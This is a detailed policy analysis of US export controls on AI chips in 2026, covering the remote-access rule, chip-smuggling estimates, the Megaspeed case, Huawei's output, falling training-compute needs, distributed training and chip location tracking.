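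Section 744.24 does not appear to stop a Chinese developer from renting 10,000 H100s in a Virginia data centre, though other restrictions on military and weapons-related uses would still apply. Selling chips from one American company to another is not an export, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. BIS would have closer oversight of the American provider but no general licence requirement for the rental. The Remote Access Security Act could fill this gap. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the bill aims to bring some foreign access to computing power hosted in the United States under export-control authority.

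The rule also does not depend on what most customers train. BIS set the threshold by computing speed, but it only exempts small Chinese customers and does not identify dangerous training runs. Developers from any other country face no limit under section 744.24.

This design is sensible for the rule's stated purpose, because an operator can check who its customers are more easily than what they compute. Officials can also write a simple licence condition, such as a ban on Chinese users at a site. But BIS cannot use the same control to supervise frontier training by companies it has no reason to distrust.

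The rule keeps the main weakness of the headquarters test. Computing power rented by a Chinese-founded company would not count toward the 12 million TPP if the company is genuinely based in Singapore and has no Chinese parent. The words "to or for" should cover a Singapore company that rents chips on behalf of a developer in Beijing. Officials would have to tell the two kinds of company apart, perhaps by checking who controls the account and who receives the trained model.

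### The dispute over past rentals

BIS also used the rule to make claims about the legal status of data centres that had already served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster call these claims "significant but contestable" and advise companies to consider how the rule affects their enforcement risk. Whether the claims are correct matters because operators signed contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars believing they needed no licence to rent out chips.

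Wiley's account supports the companies. It says that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from offering remote access to users in places where exporting the chips would have required a licence. BIS had published this position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014. The House's effort to pass the Remote Access Security Act also suggests that such access was allowed, since many of the bill's supporters thought that BIS lacked authority over it. Parekh argues that most of what the Journal described in Malaysia was a system that the US government had chosen for good reasons.

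These arguments are strong for an ordinary rental, in which the operator really owned the chips and told its supplier the truth. They do not cover any past arrangement in which an operator violated a condition in its chip licence, concealed that a Chinese company would control the hardware, or ignored BIS's May 2025 warning about training models for military intelligence or weapons programmes. Any enforcement case would probably depend on the facts of the particular contract, including what the supplier knew when it shipped the chips.

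### Responses in Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore's government defended the country's reputation without directly opposing the rule. In a statement on November 16, it said it did not condone companies using their links to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It was also discussing the details with US authorities.

AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data-centre operators should comply with the US rules. The industry had attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, so losing access to American chips would be costly. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari also planned to notify 117 approved data-centre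 projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for more guidance and support for companies that would have to apply for licences.

The US government can pressure other governments as well as companies. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or additions to the Entity List. When BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on that list on November 24, Malaysia's trade ministry arranged for data centres to be told not to host or serve them.

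Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position on December 1, telling parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that American companies' chips made in the country go only to the United States, but would not agree to similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His remarks dealt mainly with investment and chips made in Malaysia, and do not amount to a refusal to follow the remote-access rule. BIS can withhold a licence without Malaysia's agreement, and Malaysia cannot make Nvidia's suppliers equip a Chinese-owned data centre.

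### Delayed contracts and cautious lenders

The first signs of an economic effect appeared within days. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) quotes Samuel Tan, a property consultant, who said investors in Johor had become more selective but had not left. Tan expected funding problems for projects that relied heavily on Chinese customers or had no clear way to comply with the US rules. An unnamed former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the future capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

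That estimate needs caution because signed capacity was never a good guide to what companies would build. The former manager explained that operators reserved large amounts of electricity early to fix the price, sometimes expecting to pay a penalty if demand fell short. Mustaffa also reports that Malaysia's 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That is more than all of Peninsular Malaysia used at its peak in 2024, so much of it must be for facilities not yet fully operating. Some of these projects might have failed even without the rule.

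SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That sum would rent about 240,000 H100s for three years at $2 an hour each. Some of the delayed business may still go ahead, since the total includes companies that are waiting for a licence. Nanos and colleagues say that suppliers and investors are holding back from anything related to China, which suggests that some companies are avoiding even business that the rule allows.

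Mustaffa's industry sources expect less trouble for data centres that host social media and online shopping than for others, since they could benefit from the exemption for recommendation systems. American companies can still import chips, and other tenants may take the electricity and buildings intended for Chinese customers. In that case, a cancelled Chinese contract would change who uses a large cluster in Malaysia without reducing the number of chips there.

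AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models in China and run the finished models abroad. Serving users can stay under the new threshold more easily than training can, because a company can divide the work among small sites run by separate operators. Moving training to China will be harder while Nvidia is not shipping H200s there and Beijing restricts imports. Developers that lose a cluster in Johor may therefore have to use Huawei's processors, wait for Beijing to allow in more American ones, or look for smuggled chips.

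## How much computing escaped the controls, and how much a developer still needs

Hardware controls limit training only if the targeted developers struggle to get enough chips and a competitive model still requires large numbers of them. By late 2026 there was good evidence that chips were scarce in China, although smugglers had probably brought in the equivalent of several hundred thousand H100s. The second condition was weakening faster, because developers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

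### Estimates of smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from court cases, press investigations and trade statistics. The most detailed public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This total includes chips that physically entered China but not those that Chinese companies rented abroad.

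Epoch AI's researchers estimated the total in two ways and combined the results into a final figure. They first listed every alleged case of diversion they could find, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. They reduced this for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the trade. That gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by each seller's likely volume and added an allowance for buyers who used no middleman, which gave about 700,000.

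Epoch AI's detection rate is close to a guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. Two cases also make up about 90% of the alleged total, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singapore company Megaspeed. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China.

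| Source | Period | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | Up to November 2026 | 1.1 to 1.8 million (converted from gigawatts) | None given |

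These estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected forward the 2024 figure from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI used the CNAS method to estimate the size of the grey market.

The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. The figure comes from the firm's proprietary model of where every AI chip goes, and was given without a range. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s. If the chips were all GB300s drawing 3.1 kilowatts each, there would be fewer than 500,000, but they would equal about 1.8 million H100s in total processing performance (TPP). *Mass smuggling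 of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, evidently assumed one kilowatt per chip.

In December 2026, SemiAnalysis published some of its evidence. Nanos and colleagues found that the servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so servers that pass through Malaysia appear only in the Chinese figures. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they were AI systems. Nanos and colleagues estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of it were eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, that would be 220,000 chips in less than a year.

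That is good evidence of a large trade, though weaker evidence for the exact figure of 1.5 gigawatts. Smaller investigations also suggest a large trade. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the Financial Times found that smugglers had sold $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China in three months of 2025. The newspaper based this on sales contracts, company documents and accounts from people with direct knowledge.

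Frontier training also depends on how many of the chips end up in one place. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 chips would be enough for 20 clusters that could each perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. But one Chinese seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s could perform only about 9 × 10²³ operations in that period. Several alleged cases involved 2,000 to 10,000 chips, still too few to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

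Smuggled chips are only part of the computing power Chinese developers can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total, including chips rented abroad, at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That would be about an eighth of the world's total. Most of it comes from domestic chips and foreign rentals. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's computing power.

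### Megaspeed and Nvidia's testimony

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. The rentals were generally legal at the time. US officials suspect that some of the chips themselves went to China, which would have been illegal.

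Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia's staff found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000, according to Grunewald. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but it did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips.

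If the 50,000 chips reached China, they would be one of the largest known diversions. Epoch AI treats them as equivalent to about 111,000 H100s because most were newer models. In a single cluster, they could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Because the evidence is so uncertain, Epoch AI includes in its model the possibility that none reached China.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the Megaspeed case on November 16. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in the statement. Singapore police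 found no offence but barred Huang from re-entering the country, and investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he still maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

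His written testimony was more careful about Megaspeed. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Both statements are about what he and Nvidia believed, so diversion could still have taken place. Their beliefs matter legally because an exporter's duties often depend on what it knew.

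What US officials told Nvidia, and when, could therefore matter. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company. Two days before the Senate hearing, House investigators questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. According to their summary, he said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times (PBS News, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026).

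### A small agency and a large trade

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2025. The administration asked for $303 million for 2026, and Congress provided $235 million. The budget pays for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every kind of controlled export. BIS has fewer than 600 employees. In 2025, CNAS researchers found that one export control officer stationed abroad covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

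The servers in the Supermicro case alone were allegedly worth more than ten times BIS's annual budget. BIS can call on the Justice Department and foreign police for help. The Commerce and Justice departments say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. These cases probably deter large companies with a lot to lose, but they do less to recover computing power, because the buyer may have used the chips for a year or more before prosecutors bring charges.

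The Megaspeed inspection came at least five months after Commerce opened its investigation, and the criminal case was still open 17 months after that. A large training run takes about three months, so BIS is unlikely to stop a developer from training a first model on the chips unless it stops the shipment before delivery.

The new licence requirements of November 2026 have also added to BIS's workload. Nvidia could take over some of the tracking. Huang told the Senate that the company had deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone.

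### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

Chinese developers can also buy processors that the United States does not control, mainly from Huawei. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has roughly 80% of an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, so the planned output would equal about 490,000 H100s. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS licensed nearly twice that much computing power for sale to China, though most of it had not arrived.

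Huawei may have missed its target. It had relied on a stockpile of processor dies made by TSMC to get through 2024 and 2025, and in 2025 SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out within nine months. SemiAnalysis did not expect the switch to the Chinese chip maker SMIC to hold Huawei back for long. It estimated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) a month, and that SMIC could process at least 45,000 a month on its advanced production lines.

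High-bandwidth memory was the tighter limit. The same 2025 forecast put the 2026 output of CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, at about 2 million stacks. Each 910C needs eight, so that would be enough for only 250,000 chips, or about 200,000 H100 equivalents. Huawei could make more with memory it stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or by making its own memory. The forecasts for 2026 therefore range from about 200,000 to 490,000 H100 equivalents, and Huawei has not published a total to check them against.

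Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon, the best known of the other Chinese companies making accelerators, hoped to deliver 500,000 of them in 2026, but that only about a fifth of its most advanced dies worked. Chinese production was growing, but more slowly than Nvidia's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that December that Huawei's 2026 output would have about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

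Huawei has shown that its chips can train a large model. In 2025, its researchers used 8,192 Ascend processors to train Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of outside estimates for GPT-4. iFlytek has also trained its Spark models on Huawei hardware, and Zhipu trained an image generator on it in January 2026.

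None of these was China's best general model when it came out. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's processors but went back to Nvidia for training after technical problems. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites, Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. Developers say little about the hardware behind their newest models, so some may have used more Chinese chips than outsiders know.

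### Training with fewer than 10²⁶ operations

A smaller supply of chips matters less if each model needs fewer of them. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations. These included models that set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Models trained with so few operations would have fallen below the diffusion rule's threshold for controlling weights.

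In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which training adjusts a model's weights according to its results on practice tasks. A reply notes that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

Tencent's reported rental in Osaka would be enough to complete a run of about that size in 90 days. The number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability has also been falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the number of training operations this takes falls about sixfold a year.

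The researchers first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then estimated how much extra computing helped by comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had used the same methods and data within each family. They attributed the remaining improvement among the best models to better methods.

If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, then at this rate:

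**Operations needed after *t* years = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ**

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 32,500 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

The computing needed to train a model of a given capability halves in under five months and falls tenfold in about 15. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in December 2026 would need only 2.3 × 10²⁴ by early 2029. A Chinese customer could perform that many in 90 days on the roughly 760 H100s that BIS lets a foreign data centre provide without triggering the remote-access rule.

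The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, depending mostly on which Llama family they used. At fiftyfold, the requirement would fall tenfold in seven months. The researchers were suspicious of the highest rates, which came from the Llama 3.1 models.

The gains may also be smaller for developers with little hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, a method saves about 10% of the computing in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. If such methods are common, the third row of the table is too optimistic for a developer with only 900 H100s, because some of the methods behind the sixfold rate would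 not work as well at that scale.

Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, concluded from the company's figures that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations on its own could miss some highly capable models, and said Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ for regulating large developers since June, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At a sixfold annual rate, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of progress. McCandlish also expected AI systems to take over more of the research on training methods, which could make thresholds outdated faster.

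### What more computing still buys

A developer that never got another chip would keep improving its models but would fall behind. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Better methods alone, with the same computing, would have added about 0.3. A developer with a fixed cluster would therefore fall about five and a half months further behind the leaders each year.

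Leading developers also use most of their computing for things other than the final training run. The researcher Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 an hour per H100, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending.

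Some of the rest pays for experiments. Researchers find better methods by trying many ideas, and each trial needs chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process:

**Rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45**

With equally good researchers and a tenth of the computing, a company would make progress about 35% as fast. This estimate is rough because the exponents behind it are assumptions. A company can copy published methods, which takes far fewer resources than discovering them, but a developer that wants to lead cannot rely on copying. As AI systems do more of the labour, a company also needs chips to run them.

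Developers also need chips to serve users. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply it. A Chinese developer with 30,000 H100s could train a competitive model in three months, but it would have no chips left to serve its customers during that time.

Chip controls can therefore slow a country's AI industry even when they do not prevent any particular training run. Slowing the industry may be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, but it helps much less if the government fears one specific capability, because a developer can reach that capability later with far fewer chips.

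### Training across distant sites

Limits on a single cluster are based on the assumption that a developer needs its chips close together, because chips normally exchange results after every training step. Google DeepMind researchers published an alternative called DiLoCo in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and the sites then exchange and average their changes. This cuts the traffic between sites several hundredfold, so an ordinary internet connection can be enough.

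Small companies have used methods like these to train increasingly large models. In late 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on up to 112 H100s in several countries. The chips spent 96% of their time computing when all the sites were in the United States and 83% when the sites were spread across three continents. Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights, followed in March 2026. Its developers trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion pieces of text and reported that the chips were idle about 6% of the time.

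| Run | Connection between sites | Training operations | Time lost to communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 4% to 17% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 6% |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | Private network | Probably above 10²⁶ | Not published |

Training Covenant-72B took about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ operations. The percentages also don't account for the fact that separate copies of a model can learn less from the same data than one copy would. Google DeepMind found in 2025 that this gap shrank as models grew, but it only tested models with up to 10 billion weights.

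Large companies can avoid some of these problems by paying for private fibre. OpenAI said it trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google has done the same with its Gemini models. In November 2025, Microsoft connected a new site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles away, so that they could work on the same training run. These companies have shown that frontier training does not have to take place on one campus, but a developer trying to do this secretly would find thousands of chips and a dedicated fibre network hard to hide.

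As a rough illustration of how limits on single sites would work, suppose a developer wanted to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days with no more than 760 H100s in any one data centre. It would need 43 sites with perfect efficiency, or 46 to 52 if communication took 6% to 17% of the time. Finding that many independent operators and keeping all the sites running would be difficult and hard to hide. If training methods became six times as efficient each year, the developer would need only eight or nine sites for the same capability after one year, and two after two years.

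Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out. Most of the computing goes into copies of the model attempting tasks, and the copies hardly need to communicate. Prime Intellect used chips scattered around the world for this stage of training a 32-billion-weight model in May 2025. The stage has also become more important. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Radar Digital's capability index. A limit on the largest cluster would do little to slow gains of this kind.

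### The gap between Chinese and American models

If the controls have made computing scarce in China, Chinese models should be behind American ones. Epoch AI compared the two countries' best models on its capability index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, and found in early 2026 that the Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. The comparison covers only released models, and American companies may have better ones they have not released.

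The same research can help check whether computing could account for a gap of that size. At 0.55 units a year, capability rises by about 0.32 units in seven months. In the Llama families, multiplying the training operations by about 6.7 raised capability by that much. So a Chinese developer with methods as good as an American rival's, but only about a seventh of the training computing, should be about seven months behind. The ratio could be anywhere from five to 14, based on the lowest and highest estimates from the three families.

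The actual difference in computing is about that large. In Pilz and colleagues' data from early 2025, the United States had about five times as much supercomputing power as China. National totals are a poor measure of the size of individual training runs, and the US total is split among more leading developers and many more users. But the two figures are close enough that computing alone could explain the whole gap.

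Factors other than computing also affect the seven-month gap, though they may offset one another. Chinese developers publish many of their methods and can read American ones, which narrows the gap. Some have also trained on the output of American models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Without that material their models might have been further behind, so the shortage of computing may have a larger effect than the gap suggests. But American companies have had more money and could hire from all over the world, so they would probably have led for some time even without the controls.

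The gap's stability since 2023 is weak evidence against the controls, even though BIS tightened them several times, because capability rises slowly with computing. If American developers increased their training computing fivefold a year and Chinese developers threefold, as Epoch AI estimated for the years after 2021, the gap should have widened by only about two months a year. That would be hard to see in a measure that has moved between four and 14 months. It would also achieve little if the aim is to keep a capability from a rival, since a lead of seven or even 12 months only means that the rival gets it later.

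## Can control of chips replace a law that reaches training abroad?

A chip shortage that slows Chinese developers does little for a government that wants to stop or set conditions on training runs it considers unsafe, whoever conducts them and wherever they take place. A law covering training abroad would be hard to enforce, so some governments may hope to use control over chips instead.

The argument for doing so is simple. A frontier run takes tens of thousands of chips, a few companies make nearly all of them, and US law covers most of those companies' sales. If US officials can refuse chips to any cluster, they can prevent any frontier run without having legal power over training itself. This works only if five things are true:

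1. The United States can refuse chips to a cluster in any country.
2. It can find out what a cluster is for.
3. Its control lasts after the chips arrive.
4. The runs it can prevent include the ones that matter.
5. It is willing to refuse.

### What control of chips can and cannot do

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why chips are a better point of control than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can copy and share. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and officials can count them. A few companies also dominate chip design, chip production and the making of the most advanced chipmaking machines.

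These are strong reasons to use chips in governing AI. Sastry and colleagues argue that control over computing power can help governments see who is developing AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce regulations. They don't claim that chips can replace other rules, and someone has to write regulations before chip controls can help enforce them.

The US power to refuse chips is broad but depends on other countries. Taiwanese factories make the chips with Dutch machines and mostly Korean memory. BIS can claim jurisdiction over the finished chips through the foreign direct product rule, but it would struggle to enforce that claim if Taiwan and the Netherlands opposed it. It also has no power over a cluster of Huawei processors in China. At the end of 2026, BIS required licences only for certain countries and customers, so it would need a new rule before it could refuse chips for a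 cluster in Norway on safety grounds.

Officials can count chips more easily than they can learn what the chips are used for. BIS has mostly responded by asking about customers, as it did in its January 2026 policy on H200s. Under the November rule, BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. With this information BIS can identify a Chinese customer, but it cannot tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one.

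Sastry and colleagues suggest ways to learn more, including an international register of AI chips, mandatory reporting by cloud providers, and monitoring methods that would reveal something about a customer's computing without exposing the customer's data. They say some proposals in this field still need fundamental research.

Critics doubt that the largest training runs are the right ones to control. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Sastry and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a specialised model could be dangerous despite needing little computing power, and that better algorithms and hardware will weaken the controls. A government that controls the largest runs could still catch the first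 model with a new general capability, since the first developer to reach it usually needs the most computing power. It would be less likely to catch later developers.

The US government has not been consistently willing to refuse chips. It licensed hundreds of thousands of chips for China in 2026 and agreed to very large sales to the Emirates. BIS also reviews data centres with large Chinese customers case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to Chinese companies that buy chips to use abroad. When it announced the November rule, BIS said the United States was also committed to promoting American technology around the world. An agency that promotes American technology as well as restricting it will sometimes approve a cluster that a safety regulator would refuse.

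### Keeping control after delivery

An owner can move, resell or rent out chips for years after buying them. Fortune (2026) describes a case in which prosecutors alleged that two men used a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, to ship Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. BIS can threaten to cut off an operator's future supply, but that won't recover chips that are already gone.

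Location verification could help BIS notice sooner. One version builds on the signal-timing check that BIS had suggested in the diffusion rule. A trusted server sends a chip an unpredictable message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

**Maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2**

If a chip replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 1,900 kilometres away at its nearest point, so the chip cannot be there or in mainland China. The test would work less well in Hanoi, which is so much closer to the Chinese border that a reply would have to arrive within about a millisecond to rule out China.

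Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking in December 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills:

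- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. Congress would also have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making equipment, including machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Partner countries would have 150 days to align their own controls.

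Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to attach them to the defense bill, but neither chamber had yet passed the combined package.

The effect of the Chip Security Act would depend on which tracking method the department chose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections of facilities, statements from companies, and signals from the chips. Company statements are the weakest, because a smuggler can lie. Inspections are better but occasional, and Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed did not establish where all the chips were. Signals would allow frequent checks of every chip.

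In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

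Nvidia's software supports Foster's account. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes a program that can locate a data centre's chips but was optional for operators. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. By late 2026, tracking worked in data centres whose owners cooperated. It is harder when owners want to hide their chips, because they might disconnect the cluster from the internet or try to extract the keys.

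If a chip stops replying, BIS knows to investigate, but the chip keeps working. To let BIS disable it remotely, the manufacturer would have to make chips that need regular permission to run. Nvidia opposes this. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that building in a "kill switch" would create a weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit. Foreign buyers may also be reluctant to depend on hardware that the US government can turn off. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

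The danger is greater for a remote shutdown than for a simple location check, so it is a poor reason to reject both. A stronger objection to location checks as a safety measure is that they cannot show who is using a chip or what it is computing. If a developer moves a training run to Norway to avoid an American law, the check will correctly show that the chips are in Norway, but not that they are being used for that run.

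### A US developer moves a run to Norway

Suppose Congress required a federal licence for any training run in the United States that uses more than 10²⁶ operations. A California developer wants to train a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and expects regulators to refuse it a licence. It rents 100,000 H100s from a Norwegian company for about 90 days, and its engineers start the run from San Francisco.

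The table compares this case with a Chinese developer that rents 36,000 B200s from a Malaysian-owned data centre, as ByteDance reportedly planned. That cluster could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time. The table assumes that each company complies with the rules in force when the supplier delivers the chips.

| Rule | US developer in Norway | Chinese developer in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
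| October 2022 controls | Allowed | Allowed |
| October 2023 controls | Allowed | Allowed, though it could not buy the chips itself without a licence |
| Diffusion rule, never enforced | Allowed | Blocked by the country ceiling or the training conditions, unless BIS authorised it |
| May 2025 policy statement | Allowed | Licence needed if the supplier knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use |
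| January 2026 policy on H200s | Allowed | No change |
| November 2026 rule | Allowed | Licence needed |

None of these rules would have stopped the training run in Norway. The 2022 and 2023 controls did not cover American companies in Norway, and the May 2025 and January 2026 policies dealt with China and other embargoed countries.

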